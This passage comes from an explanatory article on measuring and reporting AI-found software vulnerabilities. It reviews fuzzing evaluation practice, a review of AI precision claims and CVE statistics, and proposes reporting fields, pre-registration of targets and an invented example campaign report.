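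In one of the eight, Infer found five real bugs and RepoAudit found one, so RepoAudit must have missed at least four. Combining both tools' finds gives a rough estimate of recall. Together they found 33 to 36 different bugs, depending on how many both tools found. RepoAudit found 81% to 88% of these and Infer about 20%. These percentages are upper limits on recall, because they ignore bugs that both tools missed. The tools also didn't have equal budgets.

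Researchers can use an older model as a baseline by running it with the same instructions, tools and checking as the new one. This would have shown how much of the increase in Firefox finds came from Mythos Preview and how much from Mozilla's improved search system. A set-up designed around the new model may not suit the older one, so the older model should get some tuning too.

Human reviewers are the hardest baseline to define. At $150 an hour, $10,000 buys 67 hours of an expert's time, and the result depends on who the expert is and how they work. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of teams of human bug-finders, provides evidence that teams do better when they search broadly first instead of going deep into one target. Anyone who claims that a system beats "human testers" should therefore specify which testers and how they organised the search.

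Which method finds more flaws may also depend on the budget. A fuzzer that is already set up might find more than an AI system for the first $100 but almost nothing new after $1,000, while the AI system keeps finding flaws. A single final total would not show this. If researchers record each method's cumulative cost at each confirmed find, readers can compare the methods at their own budget.

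## Reviews that grade the published evidence

Fuzzers choose their inputs partly at random, so two runs of the same fuzzer can give very different results, and a fair comparison between fuzzers needs many runs of each. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues suspect that the researchers ran each fuzzer only once. Of the 15 papers with repeated runs, 12 didn't indicate how much the results varied.

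Klees and colleagues then showed that comparing single runs of two fuzzers can make the worse one look better. They ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, and a newer one built on it, AFLFast, 30 times each on the same program. One AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over all 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. The number of crashes was also a poor guide to the number of bugs. In another program, the fuzzers produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method classed as different, and nine patches fixed them all.

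Researchers were slow to change their habits. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the studies it examined had made 30 runs per experiment. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers, chosen at random from 289 that appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Only 21 (14%) left out the number of runs, compared with 53% in the 2018 review. Reporting had probably improved, although the two reviews chose their papers differently. The experiments were still weak. At least one experiment had fewer than ten runs in 55% of the papers, and 63% of the papers used no statistical test.

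Some of the statistical tests that researchers did use had too few runs to show a significant difference. The usual test uses only the rank order of the results. With three runs of each fuzzer, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between them, and in two of those, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. If the fuzzers were equally good, that would happen 10% of the time, so even that result can't meet the usual 5% standard.

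Schloegel and colleagues also looked up 339 CVEs that 35 of the papers claimed as proof of real-world success. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 145 of them (43%) and ignored 69. Another 37 were invalid, and 88 had no public details. The share of real bugs is therefore between 43% and 89%, since the ignored and undisclosed ones may be real. In 14 cases, the software had either been abandoned years before or had hardly any users.

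The reviewers then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and couldn't fully confirm the claims. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so these results don't give a typical failure rate. One paper presented MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for ways to exhaust a program's memory. In one program, MemLock found the reported crashes only when the reviewers lowered a memory limit. The original team had also lowered it but didn't say so in the paper, and a full list of runs would not have revealed the change.

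*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review of security research that uses language models. It found at least one of nine common mistakes in each of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024. Missing run counts are not among the nine, but the most common mistake also affects reporting. In 53 papers (74%), the researchers didn't identify the model precisely enough for others to repeat the work, and none of those papers discussed this. "GPT-4", for example, can refer to several versions. When Evertz and colleagues used three GPT-4 versions to detect hate speech, recall ranged from 41% to 82%, so a success rate is hard to use without knowing which version achieved it.

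### Grading claims about AI

In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues, whose definition of "expert" precision appeared in the discussion of curl, applied similar scrutiny to AI-found vulnerabilities. They work at NIST, the American standards institute, and at universities in Grenoble and Maryland. They collected 53,057 sources, including blog posts, news reports and maintainers' accounts, because developers publish many results on the newest systems outside academic journals. AI agents judged 9,859 of the sources relevant and read in full the 1,100 that seemed most likely to affect the review's outcome.

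The review maps these results instead of averaging them. It covers four tasks: finding a vulnerability, proving that it is real, patching it and checking the patch. It also separates four levels of access, from systems that only their developer can use to models that anyone can download. For each of the 16 combinations, it records when a system first reached each step, defined as a given level of independence from human help and a given level of precision. Of the 128 steps in the map, 85 rest on direct evidence from real software, and most of the others rest on benchmarks.

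Each step has an evidence grade. The lowest is for a developer's own report. A report gets the middle grade if it includes details others could check, such as named targets, advisories or logs, even if no one has checked them. The top grade requires independent confirmation. XBOW's results on HackerOne get the lowest grade, presumably because XBOW published the totals itself, even though the bounty programmes had judged the reports.

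Lbath and colleagues chose precision because recipients can check every result a system delivers, while nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed. Precision also indicates how much human review the results still need. But it favours cautious systems, since one that reports only one bug, correctly, and misses 99 others has a precision of 100%.

The review gives extra weight to reports with a stated denominator. A report that covers hundreds of results and states its denominator can set a level on the map by itself, but a small sample or a figure that appears only in the press needs support from other evidence.

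This rule protects well against luck. Suppose 100 systems all have a true precision of 70%, and reviewers check 30 findings from each. The chance that at least one system will score 90% or more is 61%. With 300 findings from each, it is practically zero. However, the rule's denominator is the number of results that someone judged, so a developer can satisfy the rule without disclosing how many targets it scanned, how many runs failed or how much the search cost.

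For 25 of the 128 steps, no source had published a rate. Two of the authors chose the level of precision for these themselves, using evidence such as merged fixes, independent confirmations and the same system's benchmark scores. Most of that evidence is successes, so it is better for showing that a system can be right than for estimating how often it is right. The paper's list of steps doesn't mark the 25, but the authors have released the underlying rates separately.

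The problem is worst for patching, where few developers publish how many of their fixes work. Lbath and colleagues say AI was able to patch software without human help by October 2025, and cite as evidence 72 security fixes that Google's CodeMender had contributed to open-source projects. They don't say how many of its fixes the projects rejected.

### How often the best systems are right

The review concludes that AI agents can now find vulnerabilities and prove they are real, without human help and with expert precision, at every level of access. The table shows the main results behind this conclusion. A dash means the paper gives a percentage but not the number of findings.

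| System | Date | Share judged correct | Findings assessed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent for Android apps | August 2025 | 97% | – | checkable details |
| Mythos Preview, for selected partners | May 2026 | 90.6% | 1,752 | independent confirmation |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial service | May 2026 | 96% | – | independent confirmation |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model | October 2026 | 94.5% | – | checkable details |

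These results are good evidence that the best AI systems' finds are mostly real, although some critics have inferred from the missing denominators that AI systems' finds are mostly false. The conclusion also holds without the weakest evidence. When Lbath and colleagues exclude everything that rests only on a developer's word, the current level of precision for finding and proving vulnerabilities stays the same, though the date when agents could first find them without human help moves from June to August 2025.

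But at least one of the rates in the review has the wrong denominator. Lbath and colleagues say that agents that still needed some human help reached expert precision in May 2025, when developers had confirmed or fixed 94% of RepoAudit's bugs. That figure leaves out RepoAudit's false alarms, and including them lowers it to 81%, below the 90% that the review generally requires for "expert". Without RepoAudit, the first publicly available agent on the map to find vulnerabilities with expert precision would date from May 2026, a year later. This doesn't affect the conclusion about today's systems.

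The top grade for Mythos Preview is also slightly too high. Lbath and colleagues attribute the 90.6% to independent firms, but Anthropic had reviewed some of those findings itself.

### Weak points of the review

The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the scoring. They had to support each value with a quotation, and a script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources. Few, if any, of the quotations were therefore invented, but an agent can still misread a real one, as the RepoAudit example suggests. The agents that read and scored the evidence were Anthropic's Claude models, and Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, ranks highest on the map for precision on heavily audited code. There is no sign in the paper that the agents favoured it, but using another developer's models would have avoided the question of bias.

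Two authors checked the scoring. They first rated the 16 most recent combinations themselves and agreed with the agents on the level of independence for only 10. They then wrote more detailed rules and had the agents score the whole map again. When they reviewed the new version, they agreed with the agents on 107 of the 119 steps they kept, or 90%. That figure leaves out any steps they deleted, and it probably overstates how often the agents would match a person working alone, because the authors were checking answers based on their own rules.

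Collecting more sources doesn't solve selective publication, because even a perfect search can't find unpublished results. Maintainers' accounts supply some of the missing failures, because maintainers also see the bad reports. Selective publication matters less for the claim that expert precision is possible, since one well-confirmed result is enough to establish that.

The map records the best result for each combination, so one excellent system can determine the level shown even if a hundred others are mediocre. This matters especially to someone who wants to know what to expect from an ordinary system. The review's figures for maintainers' confirmation rates range from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

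High precision also doesn't mean that maintainers will fix the reported bugs. According to Lbath and colleagues, by November 2026 maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 bugs that Anthropic reported after a security firm's review (25%), and 165 of the 3,216 that it reported directly (5%). For Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports, they had fixed 82 of 87 (94%). The reports differ in age, severity and target, so differences in checking can't explain all of the gaps. Low fix rates also predate language models. Between 2019 and 2023, 26% of the bugs that Google's automated fuzzing service reported to Linux developers were fixed within 90 days.

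### AI finders in the CVE catalogue

Lbath and colleagues also counted the records in the CVE catalogue that credit AI. The catalogue gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. They could link 2,290 of the 2026 records (2.6%) to an AI finder, compared with 268 records in 2025. The share stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026.

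The true share is almost certainly higher, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder. Even if all 2,290 were among those, AI would account for about 6% of them. Most credits also name a person or a company without mentioning the tool. People who send curl AI-assisted reports, for example, rarely name their model, so a CVE from one of those reports would usually look like a human discovery.

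A smaller error could raise the count instead. Lbath and colleagues also include records that credit the company operating an AI system, so they could be counting flaws that its employees found by hand.

These credits can't explain why the catalogue grew so fast. The total rose by about 50,000 records, but records linked to AI rose by about 2,000, or 4% of the increase. Unnamed AI tools may be behind much of the rest, but record-keeping has changed too. Six organisations that issue CVEs account for two thirds of the increase, and one of them, VulnCheck, says it expanded its issuing of CVEs in the first half of 2026.

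VulnCheck also counted AI finds itself by combining two public lists, one from researchers at Berkeley and one of CVEs credited to Anthropic. It found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. It considers this close to the overall rate of 1.4%, but the two rates have different denominators. For the overall rate, VulnCheck divided the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited by the number of CVEs published in those six months. About 30% of those exploited vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a fixed list of mostly recent finds, which attackers have had less time to use.

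A CVE also doesn't prove that a maintainer accepted the finding, as Schloegel and colleagues found with the fuzzing papers. Lbath and colleagues counted the AI-credited records but didn't report how many the maintainers disputed, ignored or fixed. Checking a random sample of the 2,290 records would give a rough estimate.

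## Proposed reporting rules and the objections to them

Readers could check claims about AI-found vulnerabilities far more easily if developers filled in the same form for every campaign. Pesoli and colleagues propose a form with 16 fields, which they consider the minimum. For each field, the right-hand column gives a mistake that the field would help readers avoid.

| Field | Mistake it helps prevent |
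|---|---|
| Raw candidates | taking a filtered list for the system's normal output |
| Distinct candidates | counting one bug several times |
| Reports submitted | overlooking the work passed on to maintainers |
| Accepted findings | treating the model's suspicions as vulnerabilities |
| Candidates reviewed per accepted finding | underestimating how many false leads people had to read |
| Severity | giving a harmless crash the same weight as a forged bank certificate |
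| Exploitability | assuming that an attacker could use every flaw |
| Evidence, such as a test that triggers the flaw | trusting a plausible explanation that nobody has tested |
| Hours spent checking | taking the model fees for the whole cost |
| Hours spent assessing impact | confusing the cost of finding a bug with the cost of proving that it matters |
| Maintainers' hours | treating volunteers' time as free |
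| Patches and tests | assuming that a reported flaw is a fixed one |
| Time to the first useful finding | confusing an open search with the replay of a known flaw |
| Runs, and the cost of failed runs | taking the price of one lucky run for the price of a find |
| Engineering work on the search system | crediting the model with what its engineers built |
| Spending on models, computing and tools | comparing systems with very different budgets as equals |

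The time to the first useful finding is a weak measure because it depends so much on luck. If each run has a 1% chance of success, about 10% of campaigns will find something within their first ten runs, and about 13% will still have found nothing after 200. The total numbers of runs and finds give a much more stable estimate of the success rate.

The list's biggest omission is the number of targets. A developer could fill in all 16 fields and report 50 accepted findings from 1,000 runs, and readers still couldn't tell whether the system ran 1,000 times on one program or once on each of 1,000 programs. The form should also include how the team chose which candidates to check, who accepted the findings and how many reports are still awaiting a decision. The figure for maintainers' hours will often be a guess, since the finder can't observe them.

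### Rules for individual reports

Liu and colleagues propose three principles for individual bug reports: reproducibility, verification and accountability. To make a failure reproducible, reporters should name the affected version and give the smallest input that triggers the failure and the exact command to run. For verification, they should run any AI-written tests and label anything unconfirmed as a hypothesis. For accountability, they should disclose what the AI did, and a person should approve the report and answer the maintainer's questions.

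The case for verification rests partly on a small sample. Liu and colleagues could identify 34 reproducers (tests meant to trigger the bug) as AI-generated. Maintainers rejected 8 of these, or 24%, compared with 5% of other reproducers. For their own 53 reports, Liu and colleagues reran every reproducer on the newest version of the software and checked for tests that misused the program. Maintainers still rejected two of these reports, one of which described failures that appeared only with a special error-checking tool switched on.

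A team could follow all three principles and still not disclose that it had discarded thousands of candidates. Liu and colleagues themselves describe 53 reports but don't say how many bugs their internal review held back.

The rules already in force also mostly require proof. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that Linux 7.1 added the developer Willy Tarreau's rules for AI-assisted reports. In a draft from May, Tarreau (2026) tells reporters to be brief, describe only consequences that others can verify, and test both the reproducer and a proposed fix. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements. The draft doesn't require reporters to disclose that they used AI.

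GitHub's bounty programme now requires a working proof of concept and expects researchers to validate AI-assisted findings before sending them, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub closes reports as "Not Applicable" if they fall into a category it has excluded, which can damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne.

The CVE programme has a pilot scheme for AI developers. GovExec (2026) describes it as a way for selected companies to issue CVEs for vulnerabilities they find with their own models. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding and check for duplicates. They don't have to label findings as AI-made or publish how many they rejected.

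The pilot could also make CVE counts less useful as outside confirmation. If a supplier doesn't issue its own CVEs, the AI company can publish a CVE 72 hours after contacting the supplier, unless another issuer has already published one. The company could then cite CVEs it had issued for its own finds. The programme plans to review the pilot after six months, which would be a good time to ask participants for totals.

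The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require everyone else who issues CVEs to publish a disclosure policy but don't prescribe a particular one. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-found vulnerabilities in July, for which more than 700 people registered. Participants complained of duplicates and false alarms but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

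Researchers are mostly advised, rather than required, to disclose their use of AI. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) tell researchers to be clear about whether and how they used it. An OpenSSF working group is still drawing up best practices. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) warns that reports without a proof of concept will get low priority. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy to label its AI-found reports clearly, but the policy binds only Anthropic.

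Labels would let maintainers calculate a separate confirmation rate for AI-found bugs, but neither the labels nor any of these requirements would show how many runs or candidates came before each report.

### What medicine's rules would add

Even a perfect reporting form describes only the campaigns that someone chooses to publish. Pesoli and colleagues warn that most published campaigns come from well-funded organisations with strong reasons to report success, and that failed campaigns are much less likely to become public.

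Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem in clinical trials. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have published a trial only if the researchers registered it in a public database before enrolling the first patient. The entry states how many patients they plan to enrol and which outcome they will measure, so there is a public record of the trial even if they never report its results. CONSORT, a set of reporting standards for randomised trials, also calls for a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, how many received each treatment, how many dropped out and how many the analysis includes.

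A security team could likewise publish its list of targets before it starts, so that it can't quietly drop the ones where it finds nothing. But registration is easier to cheat in security than in medicine. A trial can take years, whereas a team with enough computing power could scan 1,000 projects in private and then register the 100 where it had found something. To prevent this, the team could commit to drawing its targets at random from a public list, using a number nobody can know in advance, such as the result of next week's lottery. It could still register ten campaigns and advertise the best, but the other nine would be on record.

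The plan should also include a stopping rule, such as ten runs per target or a fixed budget. A team may have good reasons to depart from it, for example if one file looks dangerous and more runs on it could protect users. The team can report those extra runs as a second phase. Any vulnerabilities found in that phase are still real, but they don't count towards the first phase's success rate.

Finally, the report should account for every target on the list, including programs that wouldn't start. Medical researchers often count patients who never took their assigned drug, because doctors want to know what happens when they prescribe it. If 8 of 120 programs won't build, a customer with a similar collection of software needs the success rate out of 120. A researcher studying the search itself might prefer the rate out of 112, and the team can report both.

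Unlike a randomised trial, a search for vulnerabilities often has no comparison group. Registration would make the AI system's success rate more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show whether a fuzzer with the same budget would have done better.

### Objections

Developers worry that naming targets will guide attackers, and they are right about targets with unfixed flaws. Suppose one of 200 projects contains a flaw that a model finds in 2% of runs, and an attacker can make 200 runs. Making one run on each project gives the attacker a 2% chance of finding the flaw, but knowing which project to search and making all 200 runs there raises the chance to 98%. Reporting only the total number of projects searched doesn't help attackers in this way, unless the campaign was so small that outsiders can guess which projects have flaws.

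The names of projects without findings need the same care. If a team has published a list of 200 targets and then names the 160 where it found nothing, anyone can identify the 40 where it found vulnerabilities. The team should publish totals first and hold back results for individual projects until the embargoes end.

Secrecy may protect unfixed flaws less than it used to. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched vulnerabilities each year. But Slashdot reports that the new kernel rules treat AI-assisted finds as public because several researchers tend to make them at the same time. Such simultaneous discovery is a good reason to fix these flaws quickly, but a public list of vulnerable projects could still do harm.

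A team can publish totals while an embargo keeps it from publishing details. Anthropic has published totals on its dashboard since May, while most of the flaws remained unfixed. The embargo does prevent outsiders from checking those totals immediately. Early totals are also provisional, so the team should date its report and update it at fixed intervals, such as 90 and 180 days after the last report.

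Some companies may regard run counts and costs as trade secrets. A competitor who knew the model, the number of runs and the total spending could estimate how long each run was. Pesoli and colleagues reply that campaign totals needn't reveal private prompts. A company can also calculate its costs at the public prices customers pay, which is more useful to readers and doesn't reveal what the company pays for its own computing. Anthropic has already disclosed the number of runs and approximate cost of its OpenBSD campaign, so such figures aren't always too sensitive to publish.

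A post from the Eclipse Foundation goes much further, proposing that reporters share the prompt and the conditions in which the AI worked, because these help maintainers judge whether a finding is reproducible. A company has a stronger case for not publishing its prompts, though it could still show them to the maintainer in confidence. If it refuses to give even the number of runs, it can still claim that its system found the flaws, but readers have no reason to believe that the system finds them cheaply.

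The time needed for triage is a more serious problem. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a vulnerability report, so checking 1,000 candidates could take 1,000 to 8,000 hours. But the form doesn't require a team to check every candidate. Software can log the runs, candidates and spending, and the team can list which candidates it left unchecked. Checking a random sample of 50 would take 50 to 400 hours and let the team estimate the share of candidates that are real to within about 14 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

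Filling in all 16 fields would still be too much to ask of a volunteer who reports one bug. The full form makes most sense for organisations that use a count to promote a system. Maintainers shouldn't have to log the hours they spend on someone else's campaign either, so the team running it could ask a few of them to estimate their time.

Publishing rates will also encourage teams to game them. Suppose a team could send 100 reports, of which maintainers would accept 60. If it sends only the 30 it is surest of and maintainers accept 27, its precision rises from 60% to 90%, but maintainers never hear about 33 real vulnerabilities. Readers might notice this if the team also published how many candidates it held back.

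A team can also manipulate what counts as a run or a flaw. It can halve its number of runs by making each one twice as long, so the form also needs to include total spending. It can inflate its finds by splitting one flaw into several. The CVE Program's operational rules partly address this by instructing issuers to consider whether each flaw could be fixed independently of the others. Totals can't show whether a team chose easy targets, but drawing targets at random from a public list makes such selection much harder.

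### What to publish, commit to and audit

Some information has to stay secret for a while, and some companies will never release their prompts. The table divides the fields accordingly.

| Information | When to publish it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Target list, method of selection and stopping rule | before the search | that the plan is older than the runs |
| Targets searched, not searched and without findings | at once, as totals | logs for a random sample of targets |
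| Runs and spending | at once, as totals | usage records and bills |
| Raw and distinct candidates | at once, as totals | a random sample of unchecked candidates |
| Reports sent and maintainers' verdicts | at once, as totals, with later updates | correspondence with maintainers |
| Hours of human work | at once, as totals or estimates | time sheets, if there are any |
| Results for each target and proofs of concept | a hash at once, the contents after the embargo | the contents during the embargo |
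| Prompts and design of the search system | optional | whether the system had hints about known flaws |

A hash of a project's name hides almost nothing, because anyone can hash the names of all popular projects and look for a match. A short entry, such as a project's name and its number of findings, can be guessed the same way. To prevent this, the team has to add a long random string to each entry before hashing it and keep that string secret until it reveals the entry.

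An auditor is most useful for finding what the team left out. If a report omits 5% of the runs, an auditor who picks 60 runs at random from the complete logs has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The difficulty is making sure the logs are complete. If a team rents a model, the auditor can compare the report with the provider's bill. A developer that runs its own model has no such bill, so the auditor would need direct access to its usage records.

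### A model report

The report in the table is for an invented campaign. It includes the 50 projects where the system found nothing, but doesn't claim that they are safe. If the system has a 5% chance per run of finding a particular flaw, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | An AI agent searched for memory errors in open-source projects. Maintainers have so far accepted 24 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 120 projects on the target list. |
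| Dates | plan published on 2 March, search from 9 to 20 March, results as of 30 June |
| Choice of targets | random draw from a public list of 1,200 projects, using lottery numbers from 7 March |
| Stopping rule | ten runs per project, with no extra runs for promising ones |
| System | one named model version, with no hints about known flaws |
| **Targets** | **120 projects** |
| Not searched | 8 that wouldn't build |
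| Nothing found | 50, each with at least eight completed runs |
| Candidates, but none accepted | 16 |
| Not yet settled | 27 with unchecked candidates or undecided reports, and nothing accepted so far |
| At least one accepted vulnerability | 19 |
| **Runs** | **1,120:** 840 reported no bug, 224 produced one candidate each, and 56 failed in an outage |
| First find that a maintainer accepted | run 31 |
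| Candidates | 224 raw, 150 distinct |
| Checked by an outside firm | 42 of the 60 most serious were real, as were 12 of 30 drawn at random from the other 90 |
| Estimated number of real candidates | 42 + (12/30 × 90) = 78 of 150, give or take 13 at 95% confidence |
| Reports sent | 48 of the 54 confirmed as real; maintainers had already fixed the other 6 |
| Maintainers' verdicts | 24 vulnerabilities, 9 ordinary bugs, 5 duplicates, 3 rejected, 7 undecided |
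| Severity, as rated by maintainers | 1 critical, 5 high, 11 medium, 7 low |
| Exploitability | working attacks for 3; the team didn't attempt the other 21 |
| Fixes | 16 of 24, including 11 with a test to stop the flaw from returning |
| Cost of the search | $12,400 at public prices, including $8,960 for the 896 runs without a candidate |
| Paid human work | 440 hours at $100: 160 on building the system, 135 on checking, 45 on assessing impact, 100 on reports and patches |
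| Maintainers' time | a median of 3 hours, from estimates for 15 of the 48 reports |
| Cost per accepted vulnerability | $56,400 ÷ 24 = $2,350, without maintainers' time |
| Held back | results for individual projects, until the embargoes end; hashes published with this report |
| Departures from the plan | the team didn't repeat the 56 failed runs |
| Unknown | how many vulnerabilities the system missed |
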